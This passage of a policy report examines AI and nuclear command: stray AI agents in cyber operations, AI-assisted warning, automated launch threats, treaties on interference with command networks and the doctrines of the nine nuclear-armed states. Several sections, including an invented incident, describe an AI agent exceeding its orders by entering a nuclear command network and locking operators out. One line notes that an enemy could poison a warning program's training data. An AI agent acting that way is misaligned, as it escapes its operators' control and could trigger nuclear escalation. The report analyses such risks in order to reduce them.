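An honest confession might not work either, because a government that had sent the agent on purpose would also claim that its software had strayed. That excuse becomes more convenient as more people learn that agents do stray. The victim can see what the agent did but not its instructions, and an agent that quickly explores many connected systems can look like one preparing to disable them.

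If the agent breaks its instructions by intruding into a system, this report classes the intrusion as unauthorised and any escalation that follows as accidental. If the unit had allowed the agent to enter anything connected to the air defences, the intrusion would be within its orders and any escalation would be inadvertent. The enemy's records could show the same activity in both cases.

Using many AI agents adds to the danger even if each agent is as careful as a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one military network in 500 has a connection to nuclear command that outsiders do not know about. A human team that enters ten networks has a 2% chance of entering at least one with such a connection, compared with 86% for a group of agents that enters a thousand. A commander who has cheap agents will be tempted to use many of them.

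Requiring a human to approve every step would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive. It would also leave one tired operator approving hundreds of requests a night, the situation where automation bias is strongest.

AI in cyber defence could create the same problem from the other side. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of NC3, although nuclear uses are generally "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. A defensive agent that only raised alerts would be fairly harmless, but one allowed to isolate suspicious machines might cut a launch link because of a false alarm. The crews at the other end would then have to work out why they had lost contact.

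AI that analysed an intruder's software in minutes could also help, by considerably shortening the time in which the victim has to guess what the software is for. An agent can also keep a complete record of its actions, which human hackers rarely do, so its owner could find out what it had done if somebody read the record in time. Neither benefit would close the gap in the pledges, which all concern a state's control over its own nuclear weapons and do not cover an agent in another state's command network.

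### Better warning and more time

Several Cold War false alarms came from faulty equipment or human error, so the existing systems are probably not as safe as they could be. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI could help. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, which should reduce false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect readings that suggest a sensor is malfunctioning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies benefits in planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety (keeping weapons safe, secure and under control), provided that states exercise restraint and preserve human judgement in critical decisions.

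Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to one, a president would have four more minutes to think or call someone. That would help considerably when a missile takes half an hour to arrive, but much less in South Asia, where Pakistani officers reportedly had 30 to 45 seconds to judge the missile approaching Nur Khan. Software might be the only way to assess a missile that quickly, and the human check would then be little more than a formality.

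Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, collects further hopes of this kind, such as using AI to help leaders understand an adversary's red lines or to train them for crises. She argues that the stabilising cases depend on transparent software, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. Training data is also incomplete. Engineers can train a program on thousands of missile tests, but there are no records of a large nuclear attack, and many near-misses are still secret. Mennesson and Harjani add that an enemy might corrupt the training data so that the program missed a particular threat, and that the damage could stay hidden until a crisis.

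How officers respond to better software may matter as much as the software. Suppose the old system produces a false warning in one crisis in ten, and alert officers wrongly confirm one false warning in a hundred. An error then reaches the leader in one crisis in a thousand. New software cuts false warnings to one crisis in a hundred, but officers who have almost never seen it fail now confirm half of them. An error then reaches the leader in one crisis in 200, five times as often as before. For the new software to reduce these errors, officers would have to reject more than nine false warnings in ten. This may well be achievable with good training, such as exercises that include false alarms. But a government that buys the software without the training could become less safe even though all its equipment tests show an improvement.

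### Automation as a threat

Another objection to the pledges is that automation might be useful because it removes human choice. Between two states that can destroy each other, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine set to launch when a condition is met would carry out the threat anyway.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this idea on British members of parliament and the British public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems incredibly dangerous and worry that governments will notice this advantage.

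Survey respondents accept that the automation exists because it is part of the scenario they are given. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that it had built the system and could not switch it off at the last moment, and any demonstration convincing enough might reveal how to defeat it. The nearest precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, left the final launch decision to a person. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if an attack had cut the link to the leadership. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs something similar to deter an attack on Washington.

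Automation can strengthen deterrence only if the enemy knows which acts would trigger a launch. NATO governments in the Estonian scenario know which act would do so and can avoid it. In a case of inadvertent escalation, the planner does not know that attacking the radar or relay station could trigger a launch, so the threat of an automated response cannot influence the choice of targets. Automation also removes the human who might have asked whether the attack was meant for something else.

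### Fail-safe reviews and working standards

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out periodic fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent checks of whether a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, led by the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

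Such reviews assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that these assumptions still hold once AI is involved. A model can fail on an input that nobody thought to test, and a supplier can replace it with a new version. Developers of frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and few nuclear operators understand the models. An AI-informed review would therefore have to begin by finding out where AI already affects what commanders see, including in intelligence and cyber units that do not consider themselves part of the nuclear system.

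The proposal's main advantage is that a government can review its own forces without having to trust other governments. Treaties on military AI, by contrast, are hard to verify because an inspector cannot tell from outside a command centre what software runs inside it. The proposal's weakness is that a review does not reassure an enemy who cannot read it.

Other proposals would set working rules. SIPRI suggests training standards for people who use military AI, and enough separate sources for them to check and challenge its recommendations. The Arms Control Association wants a formal and ideally binding commitment by the major nuclear powers, along with technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. It also wants these powers to give up postures that require a prompt launch, which would leave more time to check a warning.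 In July 2026, after a meeting at the Vatican, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued the Rome Declaration, which called for action on the same subject.

None of these proposals yet defines what the human must be able to do. The American practice of requiring two warning sources based on different physical principles suggests one possible standard. If satellite and radar data both pass through the same model before anyone sees them, a fault in the model can affect both, so they should count as one source. A second standard might require at least one person in the chain to see the sensor data directly and have the authority to stop the process. A state could write both standards into its procedures without revealing secrets, and fail-safe reviewers could test whether its officers follow them.

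### Whether a new nuclear state could afford the pledge

A state that fears decapitation gives up less under the narrow pledge than it first appears. The pledge rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but the state can still delegate that decision to an officer in advance, because the officer is human. In the earlier example of a state with ten weapons, letting crews fire without a central order cut the chance of being unable to retaliate from 38% to 11%, without any AI. North Korea's "automatic" strike could be compatible with the pledge if people carried it out.

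Automation would also free a frightened ruler from depending on his officers. Kim Jong Un has reason to doubt that a brigade commander would start a nuclear war on behalf of a dead leader. If there were an even chance that the officers would refuse, the 11% in the example would rise to about 55%, and a machine would bring it back down. Rulers who distrust their armies most would therefore give up the most by signing a pledge to keep humans in control. But the machine would have to detect an attack from the state's own sensors. The Soviet Union had a large warning network to support Perimeter, while a new nuclear state may have only two radars and some seismometers. With so few sensors, its machine might well mistake an earthquake and a power cut for a decapitation strike.

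India and Pakistan have both endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear use, so states with young arsenals can do so. It is harder for a state that hides its weapons. If Iran built a bomb in secret, it could not make promises about controlling a weapon it did not acknowledge having, and Israel has the same problem.

Pakistan's objection to resolution 80/23 suggests what a weak nuclear state would want in return. Such a state may have very little AI in its own command system, and it has more to fear from AI in its enemy's drones, satellites and cyber units. A promise that a human in Washington or Delhi will approve any nuclear launch does not protect its launchers from a conventional attack. The weak state would want limits on software that can find those launchers. The stronger side will be reluctant to agree, because the same software finds conventional missiles used against its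 troops.

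## Rules for cyber operations near nuclear command

The pledges on human control concern each state's own weapons. Governments have agreed very little about what one state may do to another's command and warning systems. The agreements that come closest to covering a cyber attack on these systems date from the Cold War and bind only the United States and Russia.

### What the existing agreements cover

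In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Each must notify the other at once if it sees signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or their communications and this could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording is broad enough to include a cyber attack, and the agreement has no expiry date. But the duty to notify falls on the victim, which must contact the state it most suspects. The agreement does not prohibit either state from hacking the other's warning networks. Spy software that only copies data may not count as interference, and officials who find it will often prefer to monitor it without telling the other state.

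The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities prohibits each side from interfering with the networks the other uses to command its forces if doing so could injure people or damage equipment (United Nations, 1990). According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, the rule applies only to forces operating near each other in peacetime. It therefore does not cover a hacker working from another continent, or any attack once a war has begun. It also might not cover an attack that cut a missile brigade off from headquarters for an hour, since the brigade might suffer neither injury nor damage.

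Under New START, each side promised not to interfere with the means the other used to check compliance, chiefly reconnaissance satellites. The promise did not cover launch orders, and it lapsed with the treaty on 5 February 2026.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty does not mention command networks. At its 2026 review conference, the first draft of a non-binding text referred to reducing the risks from entanglement and from "interference in communications and command and control", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Later drafts dropped those words. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that they also dropped a reference to human control of nuclear weapons, which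 Russia had called unnecessary. Several states found the first draft too weak on AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

It is less clear who wanted the words on interference removed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The final draft still encouraged crisis communications and voluntary steps against miscalculation, but the conference never adopted it. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet, judged that there was no consensus, largely because of a dispute over Iran. The next review conference is due in 2031.

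The UN's cyber norms apply to every state but are voluntary. A group of government experts drew up 11 of them in 2015, and a later group reaffirmed them in 2021. Under one norm, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. Wan and colleagues think a promise to spare nuclear command could build on this norm. Its current wording suits nuclear command poorly, because launch links do not serve the public and the word "intentionally" means the norm does not cover damage from software that spreads by mistake. In a war, an enemy's command network is also normally a lawful target.

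In July 2025 UN members agreed that a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, would take over talks on rules for cyber operations from a temporary working group in 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states can take part as UN members, but the body works by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

Outside the UN, the younger nuclear powers have few rules of this kind. India and Pakistan's 1988 ban on attacking nuclear installations does not cover command posts or radars, and their 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents does not cover interference with warning systems. The United States has no agreement with China or North Korea equivalent to the one it signed with the Soviet Union in 1971.

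### What the nine nuclear-armed states say

Governments have said almost as little about how they would respond. The 2018 US review comes closest to naming cyber attacks. It lists them among the non-nuclear strategic threats but never defines "attack". The table builds on a 2021 survey by Wan and colleagues and includes later doctrines.

| State | Would it answer a cyber attack with nuclear weapons? | How clear is its position? |
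|---|---|---|
| United States | Possibly, if the attack is "strategic"; the 2018 text gives nuclear command as an example | Clear about targets in 2018, vague about how much damage counts |
| Russia | Possibly, if it affects sites needed for nuclear retaliation | States a test but does not list the sites or mention cyber |
| China | No, because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first | Clear, though foreign planners doubt it |
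| United Kingdom | Only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence" | Deliberately vague |
| France | Possibly, if it threatens "vital interests" | Deliberately vague |
| India | No, because it would reply only to nuclear, biological or chemical attack | Clear as worded |
| Pakistan | Possibly, as one of "all forms of aggression" | Vague |
| North Korea | Yes, if an attack puts nuclear command "in danger" | Clear about the response, vague about the trigger |
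| Israel | It does not say | Silent |

Pakistan's National Command Authority has promised to deter "all forms of aggression", and a 2021 policy from the information technology ministry calls a cyber attack on critical infrastructure an act of aggression. Taken together, these statements would bring a cyber attack that shut down Pakistan's power grid within the scope of its nuclear policy. The civil servants who wrote the cyber policy probably did not intend this.

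Britain has long refused to say which circumstances it would consider extreme enough to justify using nuclear weapons, except that they include defending NATO allies. In 2021 it reserved the right to review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if emerging technologies became threatening enough. Its 2025 defence review, which Wan quotes, warns of "new and more complex pathways" to escalation.

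The British prime minister leaves a sealed letter in each missile submarine, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander must first work out whether that has happened. A cyber attack that silenced broadcasts from the shore would remove some of the evidence that the government had survived.

The French president decides what the country's vital interests are, and no document lists them. A 2017 defence review says that deterrence protects them against aggression "whatever form it may take", and names cyberspace among the places where escalation could cross the nuclear threshold. French doctrine also allows for a single limited nuclear strike as a final warning, so nuclear use could begin well short of an all-out exchange. In early 2026 France announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners. If French nuclear aircraft operated from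 those countries, an attacker could damage a network there without knowing that it mattered to France.

Israeli officials say only that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. This ambiguity makes false reports harder to rebut. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat and made a nuclear threat in reply on Twitter. Israel's defence ministry responded that the quotation in the story was false, and the matter ended there. But Israel had no published policy it could cite to show the threat was implausible.

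NATO itself has no nuclear weapons, and the three allies that have them decide on their use. In 2021 the alliance declared that malicious cyber operations might together amount to an armed attack, and that its response "need not be restricted to the cyber domain". Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits each member to help an ally under armed attack but lets it choose how. An adversary running a series of small operations cannot tell which one will lead the allies to treat the series as an armed attack, and the allies would not know either until they had met and decided.

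### Proposals for restraint

Acton first considers steps a government can take alone. Only the crew of a US missile submarine on patrol know its location, so an intruder cannot learn it by breaking into a network on shore. States with mobile missiles could likewise stop tracking them after dispersal, but this would make it harder for headquarters to protect or move them.

Other measures would restrain the attacker. Military planners can judge what a cyber operation might gain, but few are trained to predict how a foreign government would react if it discovered the operation. Acton wants specialists in foreign leaders to help assess that risk, and planners to offer at least one option that avoids nuclear systems. If an operation would directly affect another state's nuclear forces or their command, the president or prime minister should decide whether to approve it. Governments should also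 assure each other that they follow this rule.

That assurance has a drawback. If everyone knows that only a president can approve such an operation, a victim who discovers an intrusion will assume that the president approved it. That assumption would be wrong if the software had spread from an air-defence network or an AI agent had strayed. The rule is still worth having because, on the attacker's side, it gives the decision to someone who would have to manage the consequences.

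Acton's more ambitious proposal is for states to agree not to conduct any cyber operation, including espionage, against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. He cites the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later, a US intelligence centre found that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the promise and aimed mostly at defence contractors and at technology and communications firms. Later US accusations cast doubt on how well China kept the promise. Both sides would have a stronger reason to comply with a nuclear agreement, but they would also give up more valuable information.

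Before Biden met Putin in Geneva in June 2021, US officials reportedly wanted a narrower agreement that would put nuclear command off limits to cyber attack in peacetime. Wan describes "initial discussions" between the two countries, but the source is a newspaper article about American aims, published before the summit. It is weak evidence that Russia ever engaged with the idea. At the summit, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that hackers should leave alone, such as energy and water, but the list did not include nuclear command. The two governments then opened talks on strategic stability, which stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

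In the SIPRI paper of January 2026, Wan proposes that before governments agree on rules, they map how a crisis could spread between cyberspace, outer space and conventional fighting, and tell each other which actions they would find especially alarming. They would discuss the wider setting in which nuclear decisions are made as well as NC3 itself. Private companies would take part, since a firm such as SpaceX can affect a war directly.

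Wan also wants states to update old agreements, as Norway and Russia did in 2021 when they extended their rules on incidents at sea to remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. The 1989 agreement is one candidate, and changing a few words could make it cover remote interference that causes no physical damage. Extending the rule to wartime would be much harder, because both armed forces expect to attack enemy communications in a war.

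The more detailed talks would begin among allies and other like-minded states, where they are easiest to start, and Wan expects them to produce clearer signals to adversaries. Talks between adversaries would be more useful, because inadvertent escalation happens between them and China understands American thresholds far less well than Britain does. Current relations also make those talks the least likely.

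### Verification, boundaries and spying

Inspectors could not verify that states were keeping an agreement to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. Acton argues that the agreement might still enforce itself, because each state would be scanning its own networks and could respond in kind to an intrusion. If each intrusion had a hypothetical 20% chance of being detected, independent of the others, a state that intruded once would probably escape notice, but one that intruded ten times would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once.

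The threat to respond in kind is a serious weakness, however, because carrying it out means another intrusion into nuclear command, which the agreement exists to prevent. The victim might also misidentify the culprit and punish a partner that had kept its word. An agreement might make an ambiguous discovery more alarming, because the intruder would seem to have broken a promise. Publicly exposing the intrusion or suspending other cooperation would be less dangerous.

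Dual-use networks make it hard to define what the agreement would protect. A narrow definition, such as the links that carry launch orders, would leave out warning satellites. A broad one would cover much of an enemy's conventional communications, which no air force would agree to spare. A state might also route ordinary military traffic through a protected network to shelter it. A ban limited to command networks would also fail to cover attacks on private suppliers, such as the attempt in May 2021 to plant malware at a Russian company involved in developing naval submarines.

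A rule based on an operation's purpose and the care taken in planning it might work better than one based on a fixed boundary. States could promise never to aim a cyber operation at the ability to warn of a nuclear attack or to send launch orders, and to check for connections to those functions before attacking a nearby network. Planners would still miss hidden connections, but they would have to look for them, which the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan does not require.

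Intelligence services would resist any rule that covered espionage, because they want to know whether an enemy is preparing to launch. A satellite in low orbit can observe a given missile base only when it passes overhead, whereas software inside a network can monitor it continuously. Such access has become more valuable since New START ended, because the treaty's inspections and data exchanges are gone. A ban on attack alone would be easier to accept, but a victim often cannot tell whether software in its network is meant for spying or for attack. States could compromise by agreeing not to plant new software in nuclear networks once a crisis begins, when its discovery would do the most harm. Leaders also want the information most during a crisis, so they would probably need a substitute, such as advance notice when missiles leave their bases for an exercise.

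An enemy could also use a list of protected systems to choose targets. This matters less for the United States and Russia, whose large warning radars are visible from space. Wan and colleagues describe work on a US-Chinese arrangement that would rely partly on general descriptions of the core parts of NC3. For example, a description could refer to "the links that carry launch orders" without giving their addresses.

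Listing protected sites works best for the powers with the least to fear from losing one of them. A state with ten weapons and one hidden headquarters may reveal too much even by describing its command system in general terms. If it says that its launch orders travel by satellite, an enemy learns that jamming one satellite might stop it from launching. Such a state would do better with a promise that does not require disclosure, such as Acton's rule on who must approve an operation.

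### Clear doctrine or ambiguity

Suppose an army depends on ten networks, two of which also carry nuclear orders. If the government identifies the two, a cautious enemy will avoid them and attack the other eight. If it identifies none, an enemy who fears a nuclear response may leave all ten alone. But an enemy who attacks three at random anyway has a 53% chance of hitting at least one nuclear network.

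Vagueness therefore lets a state use its nuclear weapons to protect conventional forces, but it raises the risk of inadvertent escalation. A government that expects to lose a conventional war will accept that risk more readily than one that expects to win, so Pakistan would lose more than the United States by being precise.

Defenders of ambiguity can argue that explicit nuclear threats suit cyber operations poorly, because governments discover intrusions much more often than they face missile strikes on command posts. If a doctrine stated that any intrusion into nuclear command could lead to nuclear use, the first discovery would force the leader to act on the threat or make it less credible. New techniques could also make a detailed list of cyber operations obsolete within a few years.

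The unplanned growth in ambiguity that Wan describes in Pakistan's policy also affects the older nuclear powers. When Britain first referred to "extreme circumstances" in its nuclear policy, nobody had to ask whether the phrase covered an attack on software in a satellite network. A threshold cannot deter an enemy that has never imagined it, so this kind of ambiguity has drawbacks without the benefit of deterrence.

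Governments can be clear about the harm they consider intolerable while staying vague about how they would respond. For example, they could state that losing missile warning would be far more dangerous than losing an ordinary military network. This would help a cautious planner see which systems to avoid, without committing the leader to a nuclear strike or revealing any locations. Governments can also say which cyber operations would not prompt a nuclear response. Few people believe that a government would start a nuclear war over stolen data, so ruling it out would weaken deterrence very little.

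This approach helps only against an enemy who wants to avoid the threshold. An enemy planning to disarm the state would want to know what it cannot do without. The United States and Russia can accept that risk because their forces would survive substantial damage. A newly nuclear state may reasonably judge the risk too high, and might instead pass the same information privately through a government that both sides trust.

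### Three incidents

How much the existing wordings leave open becomes clearer when they are applied to particular cases. All three below are invented:

- **Spy software.** During a crisis, technicians find foreign software in a missile-warning network. It has copied data for months. They do not know whether it can also alter or block the data.
- **Satellite outage.** In the second week of a conventional war, a satellite that carries both ordinary military messages and launch orders goes silent. A fault, a solar storm or an enemy cyber attack could be responsible. Other links still work, but more slowly.
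- **Stray AI agent.** An enemy's AI agent, under orders to study a supply network, enters a nuclear command network and locks some operators out. The enemy government telephones to say that it did not intend this.

| Wording | Spy software | Satellite outage | Stray AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | No answer, because "attack" is undefined | Nuclear reply possible if an enemy caused it, but "significant" is undefined | No answer on unintended acts |
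| Russia, 2024 | No answer while the software's abilities are unknown | Nuclear reply possible if an enemy caused it, but no answer on backups | Probably covered, but no answer on unintended acts |
| China | No nuclear reply | No nuclear reply | No nuclear reply |
| North Korea, 2022 | No answer, because "attack" and "in danger" are undefined | Strike required if an attack has put command in danger, but no answer on who decides | Strike arguably required at once |

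The United States could settle the spy software case by including one sentence in its text: "Collecting information from a warning or command network is not in itself a strategic attack." It could still respond to the spying by expelling diplomats or retaliating in cyberspace. For the satellite case, it could specify that an attack is significant only if it seriously reduces the ability to detect or respond to a nuclear attack, after allowing for working backups.

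U.S. policy should give the owner of a stray AI agent a reason to disclose the mistake: "In deciding how to respond, the United States will take account of prompt disclosure and help in ending the harm." An attacker could exploit this by calling a deliberate attack a mistake, but help such as handing over the agent's records and the means to shut it down would be harder to fake than an apology. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow already encourages this kind of cooperation, since it requires each side to act in ways that reduce misinterpretation after an unexplained nuclear incident.

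Read literally, Russia's condition is very wide, because an adversary's action only has to *affect* a site whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation, not disable it. Russia could narrow the condition by adding: "An action meets this condition only if it stops or alters the work of such a site and leaves Russia's nuclear forces unable to respond reliably." The condition would then exclude copying data and the loss of a satellite whose backups worked. After Ukraine destroyed some of its bombers in 2025, Russia behaved as if its doctrine contained such a sentence. It may prefer not to publish one, because NATO could read it as permission to attack anything with a backup.

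Russia would also have to say whether an act by the agent that nobody ordered is an "action by an adversary". Workable wording would hold the adversary responsible for its software but require Russia to ask for an explanation before treating the act as hostile.

China's pledge covers all three cases, but foreign planners doubt that China would keep it if an attack crippled its nuclear command. China could state that the pledge applies "even if a non-nuclear attack, including a cyber attack, disables nuclear forces or their command". Cunningham and Fravel's research suggests that China would be reluctant to say this because it benefits from the doubt.

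If the spy software can alter data, it could also cause a false alarm, which the pledge does not guard against. China could promise not to treat a warning as a nuclear attack until two independent kinds of sensor have confirmed it. China would have to change little to keep this promise if its commanders already follow that rule.

North Korea has no known satellite that carries launch orders, so a ground relay station has to stand in for the satellite here. Under North Korean law, the response to all three incidents depends on whether someone judges that an "attack" has put the command system "in danger". The stray agent is the worst of the three, because operators have lost access and the clause requires a strike "immediately", which leaves no time for the enemy's telephone call. Adding one sentence to the law would cover all three: "No automatic strike shall follow unless officers have tried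 every other channel and confirmed physical destruction by an enemy attack." Software alone could then never set off the automatic strike, whoever sent it.

Kim is unlikely to publish such a sentence, because enemies would learn from it that a purely cyber attack on his command system would not trigger the automatic strike. He could still secretly give his missile brigades the same instruction. Foreign planners would still face the published threat, and a brigade commander whose screen had gone blank would have a reason to wait.
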